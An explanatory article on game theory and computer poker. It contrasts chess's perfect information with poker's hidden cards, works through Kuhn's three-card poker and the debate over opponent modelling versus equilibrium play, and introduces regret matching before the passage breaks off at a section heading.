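# Why poker differs from chess for AI: hidden information, equilibrium and the history of play

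## Hidden information, equilibrium and a three-card poker

Chess and poker are both long-standing test problems for artificial intelligence, and programs for the two games were developed separately. Chess players see every piece. A poker player sees only some of the cards, guesses at the rest from the opponent's bets, and can win with a worthless hand by betting as though it were strong. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. In its terms, chess is a game of perfect information because every player sees all that has happened, while poker is a game of imperfect information because some cards stay hidden.

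In 1995 the computer scientists Koller and Pfeffer argued in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that this difference splits games into two classes, and that techniques for one class seldom work on the other. The usual method at the time was to look ahead through the possible moves and score the positions reached. It had produced good programs for chess, checkers, Othello and backgammon, but very few for poker or bridge. Luck alone does not put a game in poker's class, since backgammon uses dice but both players see every roll.

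Researchers mostly agree that poker and chess differ, but they disagree about where the difference lies. One argument is that, because an opponent's habits are as hidden as their cards, a poker player's real observation is the whole record of play, which would make poker more like repeated rock-paper-scissors than like chess. Others hold that a good poker player can ignore earlier hands, or that the difficulty lies within a single hand. Still others think the difference disappears if the game's state is defined more broadly, or that ordinary trial-and-error learning can handle both games. All these arguments use the same few ideas from game theory, which are easiest to see in small games.

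### Solving chess from the end

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a chess position as the placement of the pieces plus four other facts: whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides who may still castle), what the last move was (which decides whether one special pawn capture is legal), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (after fifty, a player may claim a draw). The last three record only a small part of the game's history. Shannon left out the rule about draws by repetition, which would require a little more of it. Apart from that rule, two games that reach the same position by different moves can continue in exactly the same ways.

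It follows that every position has one of three values: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. In principle, anyone can find the value by starting from finished games, where the result is known, and working back one move at a time. When it is White's turn, the position is won for White if at least one move leads to a position won for White, lost if every move leads to a position won for Black, and a draw otherwise. The same rule applies with the colours swapped when it is Black's turn. Game theorists call this backward induction. With numerical scores instead of win, draw and loss, it becomes the minimax method, in which a player picks the move whose worst outcome is best. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

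Koller and Pfeffer noted that players can publicly announce a plan produced by this procedure without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Even if Black reads White's entire plan before the game, including the reply to every possible move, Black can do no better than the value of the starting position allows.

White also doesn't need to remember the earlier moves. The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár proved this in the late 1920s for a class of games much wider than chess. He showed that wherever a player can force a win with tactics that use the whole sequence of positions so far, the player can also force one with tactics that use only the current position. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) recount the result in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. They also point out that Ernst Zermelo did not use backward induction in his 1913 paper on chess, although textbooks often credit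 the method to that paper. He was more interested in how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win.

The full game is too large for anyone to carry out this procedure. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves per side, which gives some 10^120 lines of play from the opening. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to go through them. People have finished the backward calculation only for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and stored the results in tables. In early 2026 the free chess site Lichess put a partial eight-piece table online, which takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions. According to Lichess' *Op1*, complete eight-piece tables are not expected soon. Chess programs therefore look some distance ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Each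 position has an exact value that depends only on the position itself, and the programs approximate it.

### Why a predictable player loses

Backward induction fails even on rock-paper-scissors, which has three moves and lasts one turn. Both players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and the loser pays the winner one unit. The table gives the row player's winnings.

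| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The column player's winnings are the same numbers with the signs reversed. This makes it a zero-sum game, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. Chess is also zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if nobody takes a fee from the pot.

Choosing at the same moment in rock-paper-scissors is a form of hidden information. The game would be the same if the first player chose early and hid the choice under a cup. The second player would then face three possible situations and couldn't tell them apart. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set, and a player has to treat every situation in the set alike. In chess each information set contains exactly one position, so the player can look for the best move in that position. In rock-paper-scissors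 the second player's set contains three situations, each with a different best reply, and the rules don't determine how likely each one is.

Now take a player who always throws rock. The best response to a strategy is whatever earns most against it, and here that is paper, which takes one unit every round. Any other fixed choice fares equally badly, and so does a rotation or any other pattern once the opponent has spotted it. The way out is a mixed strategy, one that chooses among the actions with fixed probabilities. Call the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors r, p and s. An opponent who knows them but cannot foresee the individual throws earns, on average:

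- r − s by throwing paper,
- p − r by throwing scissors,
- s − p by throwing rock.

These three amounts add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and the opponent will choose the throw that earns it. All three are zero only when r, p and s are each one third. Someone who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of a quarter of a unit per round to an opponent who always throws paper.

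When both players play each move one third of the time, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. A strategy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the equilibrium result when the opponent plays the best response to it. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the half-rock strategy has 1/4, and the even mixture has 0. Exploitability can mislead because it measures only the worst case. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play and therefore has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

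Behind these definitions stands the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. (Émile Borel had found solutions for games with three or five choices a few years earlier, and believed at first that larger games would have none.) Write u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. For any finite two-player zero-sum game, with mixed strategies allowed,

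max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left, the first player must reveal x, and the second player then chooses the most harmful reply. On the right, the second player must reveal their strategy first. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, the two sides are −1 and +1, because whoever reveals their move first loses. With randomising, both sides are 0, and this common number is the value of the game. In chess, the two sides are equal even without randomising, because a player always has a best move that is safe to reveal.

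In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium strategy gets at least the game's value on average against any opponent. If the two players alternate seats, the equilibrium player cannot lose in the long run. Schmid warns that this guarantee no longer holds with a third player. Even with two players, an equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to earn more than the game's value. In rock-paper-scissors, mixing the three moves evenly earns zero on average against an opponent who always throws rock, while a player who noticed the habit could win one unit per round by playing paper.

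### Texas hold'em

Most research on computer poker concerns Texas hold'em, usually in its two-player form, called heads-up. Each hand, meaning one deal from the shuffle to the award of the pot, starts with two forced bets called blinds. The larger is the big blind, and researchers often report results in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands, or bb/100. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then lays three shared cards face up, then a fourth, then a fifth, with a round of betting after each step. A player whose turn it is may fold (give up the hand and everything put in so far), call (match the opponent's bet, or check if there is none to match), or raise (increase the bet). If someone folds, the other player takes the pot without having to show their cards. If nobody does, both turn over their cards at the showdown, and the best combination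 of private and shared cards wins. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, while in no-limit a player may bet any amount up to all their chips.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that heads-up limit hold'em has 3.16 × 10^17 states but only 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, which are the decision points that the player to act can tell apart. On average, then, the player cannot tell which of roughly a thousand states the game is in, and most of those states differ only in the opponent's cards.

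Hidden information matters less in some games, such as Scrabble. Players cannot see each other's tiles, but programs matched the best humans while mostly ignoring this, because they had a perfect memory for the dictionary. In *Computer Poker*, a 1995 survey, Billings used the comparison to explain why poker deserved study, since its hidden information cannot be ignored. Billings also listed skills that a poker player needs and a chess player hardly does, including bluffing, seeing through deception, and working out other players' styles in order to exploit their weaknesses. Bluffing occurs even in games far smaller than hold'em. Whether reading styles is part of the game itself or an addition to it is harder to settle, and much of the later disagreement concerns this question.

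### Kuhn's three cards

The standard small example comes from Harold Kuhn, a Princeton mathematician who simplified poker around 1950 until he could solve it by hand. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* uses three cards, which later writers call jack, queen and king, with the king highest. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws one card. The third card stays face down. The first player may check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player may check or bet one chip, and if he bets, the first player folds or calls. The betting can therefore go five ways.

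| Betting | Result |
|---|---|
| Check, check | Higher card wins 1 |
| Check, bet, fold | Second player wins 1 |
| Check, bet, call | Higher card wins 2 |
| Bet, fold | First player wins 1 |
| Bet, call | Higher card wins 2 |

With six possible deals, there are thirty ways a hand can play out. Each player has six information sets, one for each combination of their card and the betting so far.

Nobody should call with a jack, which cannot win a showdown, or fold a king, which cannot lose one. The first player does best to check a queen. If the first player bets it, the second player will fold a jack and call with a king, so the bet can't win extra money, whereas after a check the second player might bluff with a jack. For similar reasons, the second player should check a queen after the first player checks. For the remaining five decisions, the right answer is a probability. The equilibrium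 is as follows, where *a* can be any number between 0 and 1/3.

| Card | First player, opening | First player, after check and bet | Second player, after a check | Second player, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Bets with probability 3a | Calls | Bets | Calls |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability a + 1/3 | Checks | Calls with probability 1/3 |
| Jack | Bets with probability a | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 | Folds |

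The second player has only this one equilibrium strategy. The first player has a family of them, ranging from never betting at the start (a = 0) to bluffing with a jack one time in three and always betting a king (a = 1/3).

The link between a and 3a comes from an indifference condition. Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets. The first player has either the jack or the king, and before the bet the two were equally likely. Say that the first player bets jacks with probability j and kings with probability k. The chance that this bet is a bluff is then j/(j + k). Folding costs the second player one chip. Calling wins two against the jack and loses two against the king, for an average of 2(j − k)/(j + k). If calling is better than folding, the second player will always call and bluffs will only lose money; if it is worse, the second player will always fold and the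 first player's kings will never get paid. The first player escapes both troubles by making the two options equal:

2(j − k)/(j + k) = −1, which gives k = 3j.

So one bet in four should be a bluff. Since k is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so j cannot exceed 1/3, which explains the limit on a.

The same reasoning, applied to the first player's decision, determines how often the second player calls with a queen. A first player with the jack loses one chip by checking, whatever happens next. If he bets, he loses two chips against a king. Against a queen, he loses two if the second player calls and wins one if the second player folds. If the second player calls with a queen with probability d, the bet earns −(1 + 3d)/2 on average, which equals −1 when d is 1/3. Bluffing therefore earns more on average than checking when d is below 1/3, and less when d is above it. Since no single hand can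 reveal how often the second player calls, a player who wants to profit from an opponent whose frequencies differ from equilibrium has to find a way to learn them.

The first player loses on average at this game, even with perfect play. The calculation is easiest with a = 0, when the first player always checks, then calls a bet with every king and a third of queens.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
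|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

In the third row, the first player holds the queen and the second holds the jack. The second player checks two times in three, and the first player wins one chip. The other third of the time, the second player bets. The first player then folds two times in three, losing one chip, and calls one time in three, winning two, so these hands average zero. The first player's average for the row is therefore 2/3 of a chip. The six rows add up to −1/3, and each deal comes up one time in six, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

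The figure is the same for every permitted value of a. mathproblems.info's *Problem 203 Answer* writes out the full expected value, which simplifies to

(1/6) × [q(3c − k − 1) + d(k − 3j) + j − c],

where j and k are the first player's betting probabilities as before, c is how often the first player calls with a queen, q is how often the second player bluffs with a jack, and d is how often the second player calls with a queen. Put in k = 3j and c = j + 1/3. Both inner brackets become zero, so nothing the second player does with q or d has any effect, and what remains is (1/6) × (−1/3) = −1/18. Kuhn put the first player's disadvantage down to having to take the initiative.

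Kuhn also tried other bet sizes. When the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player has a single best strategy, which is to always bet the king and to bluff less often as the bet shrinks. With an ante of two and a bet of one, the first player bluffs a fifth of the time. When the bet is at least twice the ante, bluffing disappears. The second player bets only kings, both players can play without randomising, and the game is worth zero. Hidden information often makes mixed strategies necessary, but some games with hidden cards can be solved without them, as chess can.

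At the original stakes, calling a bet with the queen loses two chips on average if the first player never bluffs, loses one if the first player bluffs at the equilibrium rate, and breaks even if the first player bets every jack and every king. The card, the pot and the betting are the same in all three cases. A chess position has one value, which depends only on what can happen from there on, but the value of this call depends on how the first player would have acted earlier with cards that may not be in play. Schmid explains that simple backward calculation fails in games with hidden information because finding a best response requires knowing how the opponent played to reach the current position as well as how they will play from there, whereas in chess the latter is enough.

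### Two meanings of history

"How the opponent played to get here" can mean two things, and writers on poker call both of them history. The first is the betting in the current hand, along with any shared cards. Schmid formally defines a history as the sequence of events in a single game, from the deal onward. Every poker strategy uses this kind of history. In Kuhn's game, a second player holding a queen is in a different situation after a check than after a bet, and the table of equilibrium play has a separate column for each.

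The second is the record of all earlier hands against the same opponent, or session history. That table doesn't include it, so a first player who follows the table and has just seen ten bluffs in a row calls with the next queen as often as before. Including session history requires a longer game made up of many hands, as when Schmid treats a series of matches in which a program may carry a memory from one to the next. A strategy for a single hand assigns probabilities to actions at each information set. A strategy for the session may also vary those probabilities with the record so far. Kuhn's game has twelve information sets and thirty ways to play out a hand, so ten hands allow 30^10 records, about 590 trillion. A real player can tell fewer of them apart, because cards stay face down after a fold.

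## The view that the observation is the whole record of play

A strategy for a whole session can vary with the record of earlier hands, and on one view of poker it must. On this view, a player observes every hand so far against these opponents before each decision, and the cards and bets of the current hand are only the latest part of that record.

The reasoning starts from the claim that the best action depends on how this particular opponent plays, which is true in Kuhn's game. Suppose the second player folds every queen when the first player bets, but otherwise plays the equilibrium. If the first player uses the equilibrium strategy that never opens with a bet, this mistake never comes up, and the first player loses the usual 1/18 of a chip per hand. Suppose the first player instead bets every jack and changes nothing else. Betting the jack wins one chip against a queen and loses two against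 a king, while checking it lost one chip against either. The results of the other four deals don't change and add up to +5/3, so the total for all six is 1 − 2 + 5/3 = 2/3. Dividing by six gives a profit of 1/9 of a chip per hand, and no other strategy earns more against this opponent.

Against someone who always calls with a queen, the same bluffs would lose heavily. Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, generalizes the point with two weak players, one who bluffs far too often and one who hardly ever bluffs. An opponent profits from the first by calling more with middling hands, and from the second by folding them. Billings points out that in chess, strong moves punish weak ones even if the stronger player doesn't know the opponent's weaknesses. Researchers have tried modelling the opponent in chess too, but it hasn't improved results much.

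The first player can't learn from the rules what kind of opponent they face. A strategy is even harder to observe than a card, because players sometimes show their cards at the end of a hand but never their strategies. The only evidence is what the opponent did in earlier hands and what the player already knew about this opponent or about poker players in general. So the input to a decision has to be the session history plus that prior knowledge.

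In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the record of play is all a player has to observe. There are no cards and no position, and every round starts out identical, so only the ninety-nine earlier pairs of throws distinguish the hundredth round from the first. In chess, by contrast, a player who has just walked into the room can play soundly from the position on the board. Poker has cards and bets to look at, but it is placed nearer to rock-paper-scissors because the same cards and bets call for different actions against different opponents. It is not known who first made this comparison. Billings uses rock-paper-scissors to show why a poker player needs a model of the opponent, and had already used it in 1999 to separate "optimal" from "maximal" play, in the *RoShamBo Programming Competition* announcements for a contest between rock-paper-scissors programs.

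### Who holds it

In academia, this view was held mainly at the University of Alberta, where Billings and others began building poker programs in the 1990s. In *The Challenge of Poker*, Billings, Davidson and colleagues called opponent modelling "essential to achieving high performance in poker". In *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*, Schauenberg (2006) argued that this is because people play the same opponents for a whole session and want the largest total profit, so a decision in any hand can affect how they do overall.

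The group had also built PsOpti, a program that played an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of heads-up limit hold'em and ignored what its opponent had done in earlier hands. Gautam Rao, a world-class professional who tested it, thought it very strong and predicted that with opponent modelling added "it will kill everyone". But its strategy never changed, so a human could try one odd style after another without risking punishment for being predictable, and keep whatever worked. Billings did this and won at more than ten times the rate of any other human. Billings concluded that the designers had approximated an equilibrium for a single hand, when in reality "the previous history cannot be ignored", and credits a colleague, Michael Bowling, with observing that the fault lay in how the group had applied game theory and not in the theory itself.

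Some poker teachers and professional players reason in the same way. The teaching site Poker1 describes a hand of draw poker in which a guru works out what a rational opponent's last raise must mean, finds that only a straight flush fits, and folds. The site instead advises calling at once, because real players act on whim and often make mistakes in the heat of the moment, which treating poker like chess overlooks. That advice relies on prior knowledge about people in general. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* gives an example that relies on session history. An opponent bets all their chips against a player with a pair of sixes. Everything the player has studied points to folding, but over a long tournament this opponent has tended to bet too much with mediocre hands.

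Few professionals now hold this view in full. Liv Boeree, a former professional, told the magazine that players who refused to study with solvers (programs that compute near-equilibrium play) mostly fell behind. Some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium and departing from it only after seeing what mistakes opponents make.

Most of the strongest programs since PsOpti have followed its approach. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) criticize leading equilibrium-based agents for treating every hand as a separate encounter. These agents decide only from the current cards and bets, even though a session can run to hundreds or thousands of hands against the same people. Their program adds a component that reads the earlier hands.

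### A fixed opponent as part of the deck

The view can be stated exactly, most easily when the opponent's strategy is fixed and known. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis showed in *Best-response play in partially observable card games* that the opponent can then be treated much like the deck, as a source of random events with known probabilities. This turns poker from a two-player game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot fully see its situation but knows how likely each action is to lead to each new situation.

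Write s for the true state of the hand (both players' cards and the betting so far), a for the player's action and b for the opponent's. The probability of arriving at a new state s′ is then

p(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of p(s′ | s, a, b) × p(b | s, a).

The last factor is the opponent's strategy, and summing removes the opponent from the problem. The player cannot see the state s, but can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule whenever the opponent acts. In Kuhn's game, for example, a second player who holds a queen and faces a bet believes it is a bluff with probability j/(j + k).

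Each of the player's information sets now has exactly one belief, and a small card game has few information sets. Backward induction works again because the player knows how the opponent would have acted earlier with other cards. The player also doesn't need to randomise, since some single action is always at least as good as any mixture when the opponent won't react.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested the method on a game with Kuhn's betting rules and eight cards, where the player who acts second has an edge of 0.0625 coins per hand at equilibrium. For each player, they computed the best reply to the other's equilibrium strategy, and it earned exactly the equilibrium amount. The reply always bet or never bet wherever the equilibrium strategy did, and both actions were equally good wherever the equilibrium mixed them. This checks the method but doesn't show that it gains anything, because an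 equilibrium opponent makes no mistakes to exploit. Using it against a real opponent would require knowing that opponent's strategy, and Oliehoek and colleagues say only that a player might estimate it through repeated play.

### Learning which opponent it is

When the strategy is unknown, it becomes one more hidden part of the state. Unlike the cards, it carries over from one hand to the next. Call it θ. The player starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each θ the opponent might be using, and after n hands Bayes' rule gives

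P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × P(hand 1 | θ) × … × P(hand n | θ),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, worked out the factors for hold'em. If the hand ends in a showdown, the factor is the probability that θ would take each of the opponent's actions with the cards now on view, all multiplied together. If somebody folds, the player has to calculate that product for every holding the opponent could have had and add up the results. The player's own betting and the luck of the deal drop out, since neither depends on θ.

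As an example of one update in Kuhn's game, suppose the second player is one of three types, which differ only in how often they call a bet with a queen, and the first player starts out thinking the types are equally likely. The first player is dealt a king and bets, and the second player folds. The second player was equally likely to hold a jack, which every type folds, or a queen.

| Type | Calls with a queen | Before | Chance of this fold | After |
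|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Never | 1/3 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Equilibrium player | One time in three | 1/3 | 5/6 | 5/14 |
| Caller | Always | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/14 |

For the equilibrium player, the chance of a fold is 1/2 for the jack plus 1/2 × 2/3 for the queen, or 5/6. The three chances add up to 7/3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The average probability of a call from a queen has dropped from 4/9 to 1/3, the rate at which bluffing with a jack earns the same as checking. If the same thing happens again, the average drops to about 1/4, and the first player should bluff with the next jack, even though the cards and the betting position are the same as they were two hands earlier.

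Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, restates a theorem that a strategy earns the same against a probability distribution over opponents as against the average of that distribution. A player who cares only about the next hand can therefore play the best response to the average opponent. A player who cares about the whole session must also consider what each action will reveal. In Kuhn's game, a first player who follows the equilibrium that never opens with a bet cannot learn how the opponent responds to one. The first player can find out by switching to another equilibrium, one that bets some jacks and three times as many kings, and still lose only 1/18 per hand whatever the second player does with queens.

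Full-size poker has far too many strategies to list, so Southey and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from the prior and tracked only those. They allowed 200 hands per match, since people seldom play a program for much longer; Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, likewise put the limit at a few hundred hands. In Leduc hold'em, a game with a six-card deck and two betting rounds, the Bayesian players won more than both the equilibrium strategy and an older learning program against opponents drawn from the prior. In Texas hold'em a player almost never reaches the same information set twice, so what the opponent does in one situation has to count as evidence about others. For this, Southey and colleagues used an expert's model that described a whole strategy by a few traits, such as how often a player bluffs compared with the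 equilibrium rate. With that prior, the Bayesian player did about as well as the older program over 200 hands.

Following a sample of strategies has a flaw that more hands cannot cure. Ganzfried demonstrates it with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent mixes the three throws evenly, and the player is following three candidate strategies, which play rock, paper and scissors with these probabilities:

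- 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4
- 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1
- 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5

The average of the three candidates is the even mixture, so a player who gave them equal weight would model the opponent exactly. But when all three throws turn up equally often, the first candidate fits the record slightly better than the others (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, against 0.018 and 0.030), and over a long match its probability goes to one. The player becomes certain that the opponent favours paper and scissors, and plays scissors every time.

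Ganzfried's own method searches the whole range of strategies for the most probable one. Playing first in Kuhn's game against 100 randomly generated opponents, it was earning 0.573 chips per hand after 3,000 hands. The best possible reply to each opponent would have earned 0.576, and the most profitable equilibrium strategy 0.173. These conditions favoured the method because the game is tiny, the opponents never changed, and they came from the distribution it uses as its prior. Still, the gap between 0.576 and 0.173 shows how much an equilibrium player can fail to win from weak opponents.

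### Cards nobody sees

A player can learn an opponent's fixed strategy at rock-paper-scissors by counting throws, because every throw is visible. In poker, players usually don't show the cards they fold, and a player who wins because everyone else folded doesn't have to show any cards. In live games, a player who loses at the showdown can often discard their cards without showing them.

This slows learning down. Had the opponent in the example shown a queen when folding, the probabilities would have moved from one third each to 3/5, 2/5 and zero, ruling out a caller. A jack would have changed nothing, since all three types fold it. With the card face down, the first player has to average over the two cases, so the estimate moves much less. In hold'em, a player who sees only their own two cards has to average over 1,225 possible opposing hands.

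Seeing only the cards revealed at a showdown also biases the record. Suppose the first player estimates how often the opponent calls with a queen by counting only the queens revealed after a bet. A queen is revealed only if the opponent called, so the estimate will be 100%, whatever the true rate. More generally, hands that reach a showdown are those the players thought worth paying for, so they are stronger on average than the hands dealt. The formula of Southey and colleagues corrects for this by summing over the unseen cards, but the correction relies on the prior.

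Without a prior, errors in a program's estimates can prevent their own correction. The older program in those experiments was Vexbot, also from Alberta, which estimated its opponent's play from counts of past actions and shown hands. Southey and colleagues found that its estimates could come to predict that the opponent would show a winning hand every time. Vexbot would then fold, so it saw no more showdowns that might have corrected the estimate. Billings, who designed much of Vexbot, calls this a folding trap. He also describes a stranger error. If nobody bet and the opponent showed a three and a two, about the worst hand there is, the program's counts would favour checking next time, as if checking could cause the opponent to hold bad cards.

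### When the opponent keeps a record too

Everything so far assumes an opponent who doesn't change. Southey and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic but make it because modelling an opponent who learns is hard even in very small games.

The second player in Kuhn's game can notice the change in strategy. The first player used never to open with a bet and now does so in a third of all hands, and whenever the second player calls with a king, the first player shows a jack. Suppose the second player concludes that these bets are bluffs and starts calling with every queen. The bluffs now lose two chips against either card. The six deals add up to −2 − 2 + 5/3 = −7/3, so the first player loses 7/18 of a chip per hand, seven times the equilibrium loss. Compared with equilibrium play, bluffing every jack gains 1/6 of a chip per hand if the second player still folds queens and loses 1/3 if the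 second player calls with them. Bluffing every jack is therefore better on average only if the second player still folds queens more than two times in three.

The first player can adjust again, by checking the jacks and betting the kings. The table gives the first player's average result per hand.

| | Second player folds queens | Second player calls with queens |
|---|---|---|
| First player bets jacks, checks kings | +1/9 | −7/18 |
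| First player bets kings, checks jacks | −1/9 | +1/18 |

In every box, one of the players would do better by switching. Bluffing beats folding, calling beats bluffing, betting only good hands beats calling, and folding beats betting only good hands. Rock, paper, scissors has the same kind of cycle, and this is the strongest support for the comparison. When both players adapt, each needs the record of play to judge where in the cycle the other is now, and recent hands count for more than old ones.

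Igor Kurganov, a former professional player, described the same trade-off to Scientific American. When you adjust to an opponent's mistake, he said, you "become exploitable yourself", and he adjusts less against people he thinks are as good as he is. Billings saw this problem in Vexbot, which always played the best response to its current estimate of the opponent. A small change in the estimate could flip it from folding nearly everything to betting nearly everything, and a skilled opponent could stay ahead of its adjustments. Billings adds that even when the estimate is right, punishing a mistake too severely may teach the opponent to stop making it, so it can be better to exploit the mistake more slowly.

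## The view that equilibrium play makes past hands irrelevant

Either player can leave this cycle by playing the equilibrium strategy in every hand and ignoring the record. The designers of most strong poker programs have settled for this. Brown and Sandholm (2019), the computer scientists who built the six-player program Pluribus, point out that every program to surpass the best humans at a two-player zero-sum game, from checkers to no-limit hold'em, came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than detect an opponent's weaknesses. People who take this view accept that a record of an opponent's mistakes can be worth money, but they hold that a player can do without it and still be safe against every opponent, including one who remembers every hand.

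### Why a long session gives the opponent nothing extra

Suppose two players play T hands of a zero-sum poker game, with a fresh shuffle and the same stacks each time. Let v be the value of one hand to one of them, "the player", and let x* be the player's equilibrium strategy for a single hand. By the minimax theorem,

u(x*, y) ≥ v for every one-hand strategy y.

The player uses x* in every hand. The opponent may turn the record into actions by any rule whatever.

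1. Just before a hand, the opponent has some record h, which may include cards that only the opponent saw. The opponent's rule then prescribes some way of playing the coming hand. Call it y_h. It is a one-hand strategy like any other.
2. The record contains no information about the coming deal or about how the player's next random choices will turn out. Given h, the player's average result in the coming hand is therefore u(x*, y_h), which is at least v.
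3. This is true for every h, so it is also true on average over all the records that might arise. Adding up the T hands, the player's average total is at least T × v.

The same argument shows that the opponent can hold the player to at most T × v on average. So T × v is the value of the whole session, and playing x* in every hand is an equilibrium strategy for the session. In Kuhn's game, a first player who follows the equilibrium for 180 hands loses at most 10 chips on average, however the opponent uses the record of past hands.

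The argument also covers strategies that are only close to equilibrium. If the player repeats a strategy with exploitability e, each hand is worth at least v − e, and the session at least T × (v − e). An exact equilibrium for one hand would have been safe for the whole session, even though Billings blamed PsOpti's designers for treating a hand as if it stood alone. PsOpti lost because it was a rough approximation with large weaknesses, which Billings used the earlier hands to find.

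The proof assumes that there are two players and that one loses exactly what the other wins. Each hand must start afresh, so that past hands don't change the game that follows. The player must want the largest total winnings on average, so that the results of separate hands add up. The opponent must also be unable to predict the player's random choices, which rules out a player who decides by mood when to bluff.

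Hands in a tournament do not start afresh, because chip gains and losses carry over from one hand to the next. Anyone who runs out of chips is eliminated, and the prizes depend on who lasts longest, so a bet that wins chips on average can still be a mistake if it risks elimination. With two players and one prize, the whole match can be treated as one large zero-sum game. An equilibrium strategy for that game depends on the current stacks and blinds, but still not on how the opponent has been playing. Researchers usually avoid this complication. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that they gave every player 100 big blinds at the start of each hand so that each hand would count as a separate sample.

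### Regret matching

Kuhn could find an equilibrium by hand. Hold'em needs a computer, and most of the methods in use build on a simple rule called regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round of a game, the player compares what each action would have earned with what the chosen action did earn. The difference is the regret for that action. If the player chose a_t in round t and the opponent chose b_t, the regret for action a is

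r_t(a) = u(a, b_t) − u(a_t, b_t).

Let R_t(a) be the running total of these regrets, and let R⁺_t(a) be the same total with negative numbers replaced by zero. In the next round the player chooses each action with probability

p_{t+1}(a) = R⁺_t(a) / (sum of R⁺_t(b) over all actions b),

or chooses evenly if no total is positive.

The table shows one player's rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with each group of three numbers in the order rock, paper, scissors. The first two rounds are an example from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), and the later rounds continue it.

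| Round | Probabilities | Throws (player, opponent) | Regrets | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock, paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors, rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper, scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper, rock | −1, 0, −2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 5 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | | | |

In round 1, the player threw rock and lost one unit to paper. Paper would have tied, for a result one unit better, and scissors would have won, for a result two units better. In round 2, the player therefore throws scissors with probability two-thirds and paper with probability one-third. After round 3 the totals happen to be equal, so in round 4 the player chooses all three moves with equal probability, but the next result makes the totals unequal again.

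The probabilities keep swinging like this, and an opponent who did the same calculations could exploit them. Programs therefore use regret matching in self-play, with both sides following the rule in simulated games before any real match. They then keep the average of all the strategies used. Over the first four rounds in the table, that average is 5/24 rock, 9/24 paper and 10/24 scissors, and with more rounds it approaches one third each. Regret matching depends on a record of these practice games, but the finished strategy no longer needs it.

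The average is safe for the following reason. Suppose that after T rounds the first player has won w per round on average, and that neither player's regret exceeds ε per round. Then no fixed strategy x would have earned the first player more than w + ε against the strategies the second player used. Facing those strategies one after another earns the same on average as facing their average, ȳ, every time. So

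u(x, ȳ) ≤ w + ε for every x.

The same reasoning from the second player's side gives

u(x̄, y) ≥ w − ε for every y,

where x̄ is the first player's average strategy. Neither player can gain more than 2ε by leaving the pair (x̄, ȳ), which makes it an equilibrium to within 2ε.

Treating the positive totals as the coordinates of an arrow shows why regret per round shrinks. Because the player chooses actions in proportion to those totals, the next round's regrets are on average at right angles to the arrow, since the gains from actions that would have done better than the mixture exactly cancel the losses from those that would have done worse. A step at right angles adds at most a fixed amount to the square of the arrow's length. After T rounds, the length is at most proportional to √T, so regret per round is at most proportional to 1/√T. Cutting regret per round to a tenth can take a hundred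 times as many rounds.

### Regret at every information set

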